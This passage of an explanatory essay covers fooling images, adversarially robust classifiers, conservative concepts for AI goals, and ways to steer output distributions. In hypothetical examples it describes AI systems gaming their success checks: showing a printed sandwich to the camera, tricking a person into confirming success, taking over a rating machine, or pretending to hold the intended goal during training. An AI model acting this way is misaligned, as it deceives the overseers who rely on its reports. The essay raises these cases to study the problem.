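Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran such a search on two image classifiers, one that recognised handwritten digits and another, AlexNet, that sorted photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Their evolutionary algorithm kept the best picture so far for each category. At each step it altered one of these pictures at random, and the new picture replaced the current best in any category where it scored higher.

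For digits, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, though people could not recognise the results as digits. For AlexNet, when the algorithm changed pixels independently, the pictures looked like static and the median confidence was only 21.6%, although confidence reached at least 99% for 45 categories. When a small network drew regular patterns instead, the median was 88.1%, similar to that for real photographs.

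The patterns often contained something distinctive of the category. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water. Many patterns repeated one element, and removing the extra copies often lowered the confidence slightly. These results fit the ratio p(x|c)/p(x), which is high when an image has features that are common in the category and rare elsewhere, even if the rest of the object is missing.

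The search did worst on cats and dogs. ImageNet has many breeds of each, so a picture has to score high for one breed and low for several similar ones. This suggests that close negative examples make a classifier harder to fool. Nguyen and colleagues' other explanation is that AlexNet was trained on more pictures of these animals and so overfitted less to them.

An elaborate search is unnecessary if any category will do. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave several digit classifiers 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%.

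| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, one choice among ten digits | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Deep network, a separate yes or no for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | 0% | – |

Goodfellow and colleagues blame linearity. A linear score keeps growing with distance from the training data, like the log odds in the first version of the example above. The output of an RBF network peaks around a stored centre and falls in every direction, much as in the second version. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and the researchers could not train deeper ones that both fitted the data well and resisted manipulation.

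*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that ReLU networks, a very common type, are almost always highly confident far from their training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class prevents this confidence from growing without limit. But pixel values have a fixed range, so a fooling image can't be infinitely far from the training data, and a guarantee about distant inputs may not cover it.

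Training on examples of nonsense gives mixed results. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network that made no errors on random noise, but noise altered by a single gradient step could still fool it. Nguyen and colleagues added their fooling images to the training data as an extra category and trained new networks. For AlexNet's categories, median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. For digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, list as an open problem how to train classifiers whose concepts exclude highly atypical examples.

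### Newer classifiers and image encoders

Fooling images also exist for newer networks. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the evolutionary experiments on AlexNet and two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. It also tried a simpler search, which starts from a black picture, changes one colour value of one pixel at random, and keeps the change only if it raises the target category's probability.

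| Classifier | Median confidence after 50,000 tries | Share of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.9% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6% | 3.6% |

The search failed for some categories, so average confidence was lower for the two older networks (75% and 80%) than for the transformer (99.4%).

The replication also suggests that AlexNet's apparent resistance to static came from too little searching. Median confidence was 26% after about 8,000 tries per category, as in the original experiment, and 99.9% after 50,000.

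Gupta and colleagues then added a category for fooling images and retrained the classifiers. With 150,000 tries, the blank-canvas search again reached medians of 97% or more on all three classifiers. But the researchers retrained only the last layer, which is a weaker defence than training a new network as Nguyen and colleagues did.

The same approach works on encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers that other systems can compare. CLIP, for example, represents pictures and text in the same space, so a search engine can rank pictures by their similarity to a phrase. A system can also use this similarity in place of a probability to decide what a picture shows. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) started from white pictures and changed one colour value at a time to raise their similarity to phrases such as "a photo of a irish water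 spaniel".

After 50,000 tries per phrase, the search had changed 0.29% of the colour values on average. The pictures had an average similarity of 0.331 to their phrases, compared with 0.267 for real photographs of the categories. For 94.1% of the pictures, the target phrase was the closest match among 1,000 phrases. The researchers then added the 1,000 nearly blank pictures to a collection of 1.28 million real ones. Searching this collection for each phrase returned its own nearly blank picture first for 32.1% of the phrases.

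The effect also occurs in DINOv3, an encoder trained only on pictures. The search aimed at the average representation of a category and succeeded for 85.8% of categories. It succeeded less often on larger versions of the model, with rates of 96.5% for the small version and 72.5% for the large one. For BiomedCLIP, a medical encoder, nearly blank pictures matched the text of a radiology report better than the report's own X-ray in 91.2% of cases in one collection. The rate was 55.2% in a second collection, which used published captions.

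Gupta and colleagues also found that pictures with the same number of random changes performed about as well as chance, so scattered dots alone were not the cause. The successful pictures rarely worked on a different encoder, and compression, cropping, blurring or resizing could stop them from working. Mixing in some of a real photograph often lowered the similarity at first, so these pictures are not faint versions of real photographs.

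Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that a generative model could expose fooling images by giving them a low p(x). This may not work for nearly blank pictures, because image models tend to give simple pictures a high likelihood. A blank picture with 0.29% of its 150,528 colour values changed has about 440 changes. Recording the position and new value of each change takes about 25 bits, so all of them take about 11,000 bits, or less than 0.1 bits per colour value in the picture. Like a plain grey square, such a picture would probably pass a likelihood filter but fail a typicality test.

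Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can sometimes detect the problem. When Gupta and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B a nearly blank picture that BiomedCLIP had ranked above 500 real X-rays, its output described the picture as having no diagnostic content. This was a single example, and the researchers had explicitly asked whether the picture was a lung X-ray.

Without such a prompt, these models often answer anyway. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 73% of questions when an all-black image replaced the real one, and 74% when noise replaced it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave five models an explicit "unknown" option, and none chose it when there was no image. With heavy noise, two of the five chose it about 80% of the time and the others almost never did. Neither experiment searched for pictures that maximise an answer's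 probability, so they show that these models often fail to abstain, but not how far a search could raise that probability.

### Adding an image prior

Researchers also maximise category scores to find out what a network has learned. This technique, activation maximisation, searches for the input that most strongly activates a chosen output or internal unit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to make a picture "representative of a class". Its penalty on large pixel values produced some recognisable features, such as dog faces and fox ears. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the method without the penalty, the network's confidence reached 99.99%, but the pictures were mostly unrecognisable. Restoring the penalty made them clearer and slightly lowered the confidence.

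The penalty is a crude image prior, a term that favours pictures that are plausible in general. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses an identity that shows what a perfect prior would do:

log p(x, c) = log p(c|x) + log p(x)

Since p(c) is the same for every picture, maximising this sum is the same as maximising p(x|c). Adding an exact prior therefore turns the third selection rule into the second. In the two-class example, it moves the answer from infinity to the class mode. For photographs, the result would probably be overly smooth or cartoon-like, like the high-density pictures that Karczewski and colleagues found.

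A generator network can serve as a learned prior. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) searched over a generator's input codes, instead of over pixels, to find a picture that strongly activated a neuron. This search can only return pictures that the generator can produce, which rules out most of the static. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, reports much better image quality than with pixel searches. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) added a prior on the codes, which made the pictures better and more varied.

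A much simpler restriction can also help. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) maximised CLIP similarity without a generator. It built each picture as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels and adjusted all the layers at once. It also shifted the picture and added noise at each step, so that a pattern had to score well despite small changes. Adjusting pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Using shifts, noise and several CLIP models together gave some structure, and using the layers as well gave recognisable volcanoes, city streets and flags.

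Fort and Whitaker's search still found shortcuts. CLIP responds to written words, so the pictures tended to spell out the prompt. To discourage this, they subtracted some of the similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". They report that quality varied between runs and prompts, and that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

Gupta and colleagues' nearly blank pictures and Fort and Whitaker's volcanoes both come from maximising similarity to a phrase under CLIP models, so the score alone doesn't determine what the result looks like. As in the two-class example, much of the result's appearance depends on where the search starts and which changes it can make. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise attributed the geometric patterns in the first fooling images to the way the evolutionary search drew its pictures.

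Activation maximisation now works on transformers too. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use it to visualise what networks have learned and to create inputs that fool them. *VITAL* (2025) replaces maximisation with a search for a picture whose internal features have the same distribution as those of real reference pictures, which is closer to looking for a typical member of the category.

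### Adversarially trained classifiers

The strongest evidence that maximising a category probability can give recognisable pictures comes from adversarially trained classifiers. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L, a measure of error, on the training pictures. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst small change δ to each picture:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, y is the correct category, and ε limits the size of the change. The classifier can then no longer rely on patterns too faint for people to notice.

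Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used such a classifier to generate pictures:

1. Fit a multivariate bell curve to the training pictures of the chosen category.
2. Draw a random picture from it, which serves as a blurry starting point.
3. Change the pixels step by step to raise the category's score.
4. Keep the result within a fixed distance of the starting point.

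The pictures were varied and often realistic, although the ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate. Two standard measures of quality gave conflicting results. The Inception Score is higher when a separate network classifies the pictures confidently and the pictures cover many categories. They scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading generator, and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features of the whole set of generated pictures with those of a set of real ones, and a lower score is better. The pictures scored 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4.

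Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. That would raise the Inception Score, which rewards confident classification. The second measure is closer to a test of typicality, and the pictures fell well short on it.

Later research found the same property in other robust models. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) reports it for randomised smoothing, another way to make classifiers robust. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) extends the finding to CLIP, where a search can target any text. Different random starts lead the search to different pictures with the same content.

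Changes that alter these classifiers' answers can also alter people's. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo altered photographs to change a robust classifier's answer. The changes were at most 30 in size, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds often changed their answers too, but random changes of the same size had no effect.

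But robustness alone doesn't put the maximum near typical members of the category. In the two-class example, training against shifts of up to 0.5 halves the slope of the log odds. At x₁ = 10, the classifier's probability for class c falls from 99.9999998% to about 99.995%, but it still rises towards 100% as x₁ grows. Santurkar and colleagues avoid such extremes by starting from plausible colours and shapes and limiting how far the image can move from there. Their limit for ImageNet was 40, more than 13 times the size of the changes used to train the classifier.

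*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) explains the pictures using energy, a score that is low for probable objects. In this account, adversarial training also shapes the energy around real pictures, so the classifier learns something about p(x) as well as p(c|x). This knowledge is incomplete. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) finds that robust classifiers and classifiers trained directly as energy models have different strengths in accuracy, robustness and generation. It proposes aligning the energies of real, generated and adversarial pictures to narrow the gaps.

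Adversarial training also assumes that a small change to a picture never alters its correct category. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that standard attacks made about 10% of CIFAR-10 test pictures invalid, meaning people could no longer see the original category clearly. Some training pictures may therefore have the wrong label after the change.

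The choice of negative examples still matters for robust classifiers. Santurkar and colleagues trained one to tell horses from zebras and used it to turn zebras into horses. One version appeared to associate horses with blue sky, so raising the "horse" score did not reliably turn the animal into a horse. They suggest training on richer data, where a classifier can't succeed by using the background.

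## Can a category safely be given to an AI system as its goal?

An AI system told to make something in a category, such as a screwdriver, may produce something that technically fits but is useless or dangerous. Researchers have proposed narrower, "conservative" concepts meant to exclude strange cases, but a strong search may still find some. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is, partly because machine learning has become very good at learning complicated concepts such as the human face.

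### Variables that the goal leaves out

Taylor and colleagues start from a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that when a system's goal depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result can be very bad.

A variable that the goal ignores becomes extreme only if something pushes it there. In the two-class example of the previous section, the irrelevant numbers kept their starting values. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo was trained to win regardless of margin, so when it was far ahead it often played moves that a human teacher would not recommend. Extremes are more likely when the ignored variable affects something scarce, such as money, time or material.

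The main example in the paper is a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, represented in the simplest case by detailed 3D scans. Its users probably want a fairly average screwdriver, but a tiny one may be cheaper and easier to make. Suppose the learned concept ignores size, and the system has to make as many screwdrivers as possible from a kilogram of steel. If an ordinary screwdriver takes 100 grams, the system can make ten. A copy that is a hundredth as long, wide and thick takes a millionth as much steel, so the system can make ten million of them.

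The most obvious design is to train a classifier on the examples and then make whatever it most confidently classifies as a screwdriver. As the fooling images showed, this can go wrong even when there is enough steel. Taylor and colleagues explain that a classifier needs negative examples like those it will encounter in use. The training set may contain hammers and spoons, but a search for high confidence leads to odd objects that nobody thought to include. Adding those objects to the training set helps only partly, as in the retraining experiments, and people would have to label objects they find hard to judge.

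Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from people's behaviour, has some of the same problems. It may learn a simple reward that separates the good examples from the bad ones, and maximising that reward can again produce an edge case.

### Simple and conservative concepts

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an online encyclopedia entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains the proposed remedy with a guessing game. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four categories fit these answers:

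| Category | Number of members | Largest member |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinite | None |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 19 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 19 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 19 |

The simplest category is "all odd numbers", but it includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are very unlike the examples. A conservative concept, like the second and third categories, is simple and includes as few things as possible. The last category is the narrowest, but it is only a list of the examples, so a system that learned it could never make anything new. Taylor and colleagues point out that such a system might report that it can't make a screwdriver, because it can't copy any of the 10,000 examples to the precision of the scans.

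A reader of the Arbital entry suggested getting the same result with an ordinary classifier by penalising false positives 100 times as heavily as false negatives. But "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven answers, so a heavier penalty leaves its score unchanged. Yudkowsky is concerned about this kind of case, where the data are ambiguous in a way that nobody has noticed.

It helps to assume that the positive examples are random draws from the category, because narrower categories then make them more probable. Each of the nine odd numbers from 3 to 19 has a 1 in 9 chance of being drawn, while each of the 50 odd numbers below 100 has a 1 in 50 chance. Over four draws, the narrower category makes the observed numbers (50/9)⁴, or about 950, times as probable. A list of only the four observed numbers raises their probability by a further factor of about 26, so the system also needs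 a preference for simple descriptions.

This is again the difference between p(x|c) and p(c|x). A generative model of screwdrivers can only give probability to tiny ones by taking it from others, while a classifier can score tiny ones highly without lowering any other score.

### Smiles and burritos

An early proposal for making AI safe was to train a system on smiling faces, as examples of what it should bring about. According to the Arbital entry, a system with the simplest concept of a smile might turn all the matter it could reach into microscopic smiley faces, because far more of those would fit than smiling people. A system with a conservative concept might accept only smiles on the faces of real people who are feeling pleasure.

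The entry also applies conservatism to the methods a system uses. A conservative planner might produce smiles only by methods similar to those that already produce them. It would not invent new drugs, but it might give people existing ones, such as heroin. Yudkowsky therefore regards conservatism as one part of a safe design, because it brings the outcome closer to what people intended, but familiar things produced by familiar methods can still be harmful.

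The burrito problem is a more modest test, in which a system sees five burritos and five other objects and must make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the other objects contained botulinum toxin, the simplest rule for telling the two groups apart need not exclude it. The designers could add a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a negative example, but the system might then use ricin, and if they added ricin it might use radioactive iodine. A conservative concept would ideally exclude all three because none of the five good burritos contained them. The designers would then need good examples instead of a list of every danger.

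A conservative system also rejects harmless things that are unfamiliar. If none of the five burritos contained sweetcorn, it might treat sweetcorn like a poison. Five examples are too few to show which differences matter, so the system would have to refuse many good burritos or rely on other knowledge about food.

The concept also has to apply to the burrito itself, not a picture of it, since a safe burrito and a poisonous one can look the same on camera. Taylor and colleagues give a similar example of a system that has to put a sandwich in a room. It could instead hold a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, put a rock of the right weight on the scale, and trick a person into pressing the button that confirms success.

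A conservative planner asked to make a burrito would buy the ingredients and cook them, because people usually make burritos that way, even if it could build one with microscopic machines. When an unusual method has real advantages, the planner could instead flag it and ask the user to approve it.

Flagging unusual steps could also limit the damage when another safeguard fails. Suppose a system has a rule against large side effects, but a loophole in the rule lets it turn everything within reach into pink cars. Its plan would include steps that no previously approved plan contained, such as taking stars apart for material, so the system would flag them for the user instead of carrying them out automatically. The user would then have to recognise the danger, which may be difficult if the plan is long or technical.

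### How a system might learn a conservative concept

Taylor and colleagues consider several methods, and each has a known weakness.

A generative model such as a GAN could learn to make objects that its second network accepts as real. But a system may be much better at detecting differences than at making accurate copies. If the objects are screwdrivers and the system can't match the exact shades of paint on the originals, the second network can reject everything it makes. The system could compare only the important features, after a network has compressed each object into a short description. But that network may describe a very strange object as an ordinary screwdriver.

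**Anomaly detection.** The system could refuse to make anything a detector flags as unlike the examples. As an earlier section explained, no detector works against every source of unfamiliar inputs, and a search is a particularly difficult source. The search continues with only the candidates that pass, so it can end up exploiting the detector's mistakes without any intention to deceive.

**Accepting only unambiguous positives.** The system could keep every plausible definition of the category and accept an object only if it fits all of them. Taylor and colleagues introduce the idea with an old story they call a parable, about a neural network that the US Army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network learned to measure brightness. A better system would detect that "Soviet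 tank" and "bright picture" both fit its data and ask about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day.

This works only if the system considers the right definitions. If it has no variable for the weather, it can't be uncertain about whether the weather matters. Statistical guarantees for such methods also usually assume that new cases resemble old ones. Under this kind of assumption, conformal prediction can list plausible labels for each input and include the right one about, say, 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues consider 95% far too low where a single error could do great harm. The assumption fails if the system's own behaviour changes what it encounters, for example if the Soviets start disguising their tanks in response.

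### Christiano's alternatives

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) suggested a different way to handle uncertainty about a category. The system would keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" means and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing.

Maximising p(c|x), the probability that x belongs to category c, can be conservative if that probability reflects real doubt about what the category means. In the number game, suppose a system gives "all odd numbers" a probability of 50%, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" 30%, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" 20%. The number 7 fits all three definitions, so it belongs to the category with a probability of 100%. The probability is 80% for 9 and 50% for 9⁹⁹⁹, so maximising it gives a modest number like 7. If the system considered only "all odd numbers", 9⁹⁹⁹ would also score 100%.

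Yudkowsky replied that the system might not be uncertain enough about what counts as a burrito. If the good examples were fresh burritos and the bad ones were stale, the highest probability might belong to something fresher than any real burrito. A definition under which a burrito can be too fresh would prevent this, but the system might not include one among the definitions it considers. It might also learn how people judge burritos and then make a strange object whose appearance makes them completely certain it is a burrito. Yudkowsky accepted that the method might be conservative in practice if the system considered enough definitions.

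In a second comment three days later, Christiano (2016) argued that designers may not need to build in conservatism. He had little hope that a system would extend a concept from examples as people intended. But if a reliable judge can decide whether something is a burrito, designers can reward the system for passing the judge's tests. A system that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will then use it, because safe choices earn the most reward.

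Yudkowsky thought building such a judge would be harder than generalising cautiously from examples. The judge might not know about a new poison, or the system might take control of the machine that reports the ratings. Christiano thought the judge would probably need to be only modestly more capable than the system. If the judge checks one burrito in 100, and each check uses 50 times the resources the system used on that burrito, checking adds only 50% to the total resources used. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy by which the judge could succeed.

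Random checks of this kind can train a system to avoid making burritos that fail, but if it still made poisoned ones, the checks would miss 99 out of 100. The method is therefore better suited to tasks where a single failure does limited damage.

### Loopholes inside a conservative concept

The Arbital entry itself raises the main objection, which is that a system usually also has to choose among the members of a category, for example by picking the cheapest or the fastest to make. A strong search for the cheapest member may find a dangerous one, even if the concept excludes nearly all dangerous things.

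Suppose a million possible burritos fit a conservative concept, and one of them contains spoiled meat. A system that picks at random has a one in a million chance of choosing it. But spoiled meat is cheap, and if it makes that burrito the cheapest of all, a system that minimises cost will choose it every time. The share of dangerous members limits the risk from random choice, but it can't be used to predict which member a search will pick. Quantilizers, which choose at random from among the better options, address part of this problem.

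The entry suggests two further safeguards. The system could ask a person to check anything unusual, or the definition of "conservative" could exclude any object that is unique in having the property the system is looking for. The cheapest burrito would then count as exceptional because it is the cheapest. But everything a system plans is special in that the system planned it, so a careless version of this rule could exclude everything.

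Taylor and colleagues are also unsure whether a natural definition exists. People seem to have an intuition about which screwdrivers are ordinary, but that intuition may not correspond to any single property a system could learn.

### The face analogy

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questioned whether learned concepts are likely to be so badly wrong. Her essay lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably cause an existential catastrophe. She challenges Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by almost the right values could be worthless. In his example, a system has every human value except a dislike of boredom, so it fills the future with repetitions of one perfect moment.

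Grace answered that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, but image generators don't leave out noses. She showed eight faces, without picking the best, from a website that generates pictures of people who don't exist, and all looked normal. She had once seen a face made of neon green goo there, but thought developers could make such failures very rare. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. But a system that learns from many examples tends to make smaller errors of a different kind.

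Small errors may also be tolerable. People's values differ, so a system whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than another person. More data should bring a system's values closer to the intended ones. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the intended goal during training, because its real goal could be almost anything.

This argument answers the question of whether a system can learn a complicated concept, and the evidence from faces is strong. Some critics replied that they had never worried about this. They expected a very capable system to understand human values but not act on them. Others recalled that in the late 2000s, before deep learning succeeded, many people had doubted that a system could learn such concepts before it became dangerous.

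### Would the most face-like picture look human?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor and colleagues wrote their paper, replied that he would take notice when the picture a system rated most face-like looked human. He was addressing a different question, whether a learned score still works when a system searches for the highest value. A score can rank ordinary faces well and still give its highest value to something that is not a face.

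Others objected that image generators sample from a distribution of pictures, so more computing power or training makes the faces more realistic, not more extreme. One commenter also suggested that "most face-like" could mean the output from the most likely input. The random inputs of a GAN usually follow a bell curve, which is densest at zero. When the commenter set all the inputs of StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN, to zero, it produced an ordinary human face.

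That face comes from the densest point in the space of inputs, but it isn't the mode in the space of pictures. For a generator G that turns each input z into a different picture, the density on the surface of possible pictures is

p(picture) = p(z) / √det(JᵀJ)

Here J is the matrix of slopes of G at z, and the square root measures how much G stretches a small region around z. A less probable input can therefore give a picture with higher probability density if G squeezes the region around that input. The peak moved for the same reason in the earlier example of a quantity and its logarithm.

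In StyleGAN2, the density of the input is even less informative. The network first rescales every list of input numbers to the same magnitude, so doubling all the numbers lowers the density but gives the same picture. Only the direction of the list matters, and every direction is equally likely. A list of zeros has no direction, so it is also unlike any input the network was trained on. It probably gives an ordinary face because zero lies midway between all the directions.

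Pixels pose a further difficulty because StyleGAN2's pictures have no ordinary density in the space of all pictures. A colour picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, while StyleGAN2's main input has only 512. Even with the extra noise it uses for details such as hair, its pictures form a surface with no volume in that space. Adding a little noise to the output creates a density, but Friedman and Weiss's results for other GANs suggest that the picture with the highest density would then be smooth or blurred.

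Neither kind of densest picture is the one that Soares had in mind. The table separates the possibilities.

| Way of choosing a picture | What it selects | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Give the generator random inputs | A sample from its distribution of faces | An ordinary face |
| Set StyleGAN2's inputs to zero | The densest point in input space | An ordinary face |
| Find the highest density over pixels | The mode of p(x\|face) | A smooth or blurred picture |
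| Maximise a classifier's face score | The maximum of p(face\|x) | Often unrecognisable |

The evidence in the last row comes from searches against ordinary classifiers, and adversarially trained classifiers can do better. So Soares's doubt is well founded for ordinary scorers, but the evidence does not show that every learned scorer must fail.

### Low and high stakes

Mistakes can also do more harm when a system makes decisions than when it draws faces. If a generator produces one grotesque face in a million, it probably does little harm, and developers can use the failure to improve the next version. If a system that controls something important makes a mistake, they may not get a chance to correct it. At the same error rate, a system that makes a million independent decisions has a 63% chance of making at least one error, and good average performance doesn't limit how bad that error could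 be.

A system that acts well 999,999 times out of a million is far better than one whose every action serves a worthless goal, so evidence for the first should reassure anyone who expected the second. But an error rate measured in testing applies only while the system meets similar cases. If it searches for high scores, it may seek out the rare errors, as in the example of the spoiled burrito.

People are also much better at judging faces than plans. Almost anyone can tell at a glance whether a picture shows a normal face, but a bad plan for an economy or a laboratory can look good. A system that learns from people's ratings may therefore learn to produce plans that look good to the raters, whether or not they would work. Fixing this would require getting the system to report the information it has about a plan's consequences, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

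Anyone who raises this objection accepts much of Grace's point. A system can learn a concept as complicated as human values when people can label examples reliably, but for many important decisions nobody can.

### Will capable systems maximise at all?

Grace also doubts that capable systems will search for the highest score. Exact maximisation takes too much computation for any real system, so the question is how closely systems will approach it. Her range starts with a thermostat. A system near the other end keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. Many useful systems could stay near the thermostat end. A household robot might follow a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", and tidy the house reliably without looking for new ways to do it.

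Economic pressure could favour either more or less goal-directed systems. Customers want systems that achieve goals without step-by-step instructions, but if strong maximisers cause trouble whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to prefer milder ones. Grace compares this with employers, who often prefer staff who follow rules over those who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. She adds that customers would probably still choose systems that are more goal-directed than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

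Since 2022, companies have released many AI agents that carry out long tasks. This weakens the suggestion that demand might remain mostly for systems that just turn an input into an output. But these agents don't necessarily maximise anything, because an agent can finish a task without searching every possible plan for the best one.

Some defenders of the face analogy expect planning systems to resemble image generators. Such a planner would draw from a learned distribution of realistic plans and use a score to steer towards good ones. If the score were a poor measure of what is good, the planner would produce a realistic but bad plan, much as an image generator might return a convincing picture of a corpse when someone asked for a happy person. This failure is less bizarre than a world full of microscopic smiley faces, but it may be harder to notice.

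Critics reply that strong steering restores the score's influence. Even a defender of such planners observed that giving the scorer more weight produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. Weak steering keeps plans close to what people have done before, which limits what the system can achieve. A cure for a disease, for example, may require a plan unlike any earlier one. Developers still use reinforcement learning, which directly rewards high scores, to take systems beyond human performance.

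Training a system with a score doesn't necessarily make it search for whatever would score highest. A person who values friendship doesn't usually seek out whatever would produce the strongest feeling of friendship, and might avoid a drug that did. An AI system could likewise have goals that guide its choices without looking for inputs that exploit its own judgement. Whether a particular system looks for such inputs depends on how it chooses its actions, which we can't infer from the quality of its learned concepts.

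## How can output be steered towards a goal and stay typical, and is that safe?

A system can pursue a goal by sampling from its base distribution, the distribution of its ordinary outputs, and making high-scoring outputs more frequent, rather than searching for the highest score. If it favours high scores only modestly, strange outputs stay rare. But any flaws in its ordinary outputs remain, and favouring high scores strongly enough brings back the problems of maximisation.

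### Five ways to change a base distribution

Each method below multiplies the base distribution, p(x), by a weight and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| Method | Weight | Largest possible increase in an output's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on category c | p(c\|x) | 1/p(c) times |
| Guidance with strength g, at least 1 | p(c\|x)^g | 1/p(c)^g times |
| KL-regularised reward | exp(r(x)/β) | No general limit |
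| Best-of-n | F(x)^(n−1) | n times |
| Quantilization | 1 in the top-scoring fraction q, 0 elsewhere | 1/q times |

Conditioning on a category c uses Bayes' rule to give the distribution p(x|c). If one picture in ten shows a dog, conditioning on "dog" makes any picture at most ten times as common as before. Guidance exaggerates the category by raising p(c|x), the probability of the category given the picture, to a power g. With g = 2, the limit in this example becomes 100 times.

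Best-of-n draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. p(x) is the probability that a single draw is x, and F(x) is the probability that a single draw scores lower than x. If one draw is x, the other n − 1 all score lower with probability F(x)^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be x, so best-of-n returns x with probability n × p(x) × F(x)^(n−1), which is at most n × p(x).

The third method is the usual aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to earn a high reward r(x) from a reward model. A penalty, with strength β, discourages the trained distribution π from moving far from p. Training tries to maximise

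E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π‖p)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let π\* be the distribution proportional to p(x) × exp(r(x)/β), and let Z be the sum of p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs. Substituting these into the objective gives

β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is greatest when π equals π\*, so π\* is optimal. Guidance is the special case in which the reward is log p(c|x) and β is 1/g.

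### Guidance in the two-class example

In the earlier two-class example, the first number in each list averages +1 in class c and −1 in the other class, and maximising p(c|x) sends it to infinity. Let the base distribution be the equal mixture of both classes. Setting the slope of the guided density to zero then gives

x₁ = 1 + 2(g − 1) / (1 + e^(2x₁))

| Strength g | Peak of the first number | Share of genuine members beyond the peak |
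|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.65 | 26% |
| 100 | 2.45 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.41 | About 1 in 30 million |

The base distribution slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Guidance also reduces variety, so at g = 100 the first number varies only about half as much as it does among genuine members. The classifier doesn't depend on the other 3,071 numbers, so p(x) alone determines them and they still look like random noise. A sample from the guided distribution therefore stays in the thin shell where genuine members lie, but the distribution's mode would again be zero everywhere except in the first number.

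The drift is slow partly because log p(c|x) can never rise above zero, so once the classifier is confident, drifting further adds little reward. If a developer instead uses the log odds, 2x₁, as the reward, every object keeps the same rank, but with β = 1/g the peak moves to about 2g + 1, which is 21 for g = 10 and 201 for g = 100. The same penalty strength can therefore give a reasonable output or an absurd one, depending on the scale of the score.

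Practical diffusion guidance only approximates the guided distribution. At each noise level t, the sampler replaces its usual direction with

∇log p_t(x) + g ∇log p_t(c|x)

Many image generators have no separate classifier. They use Bayes' rule to get the second gradient, subtracting the network's estimate without the prompt from its estimate with the prompt.

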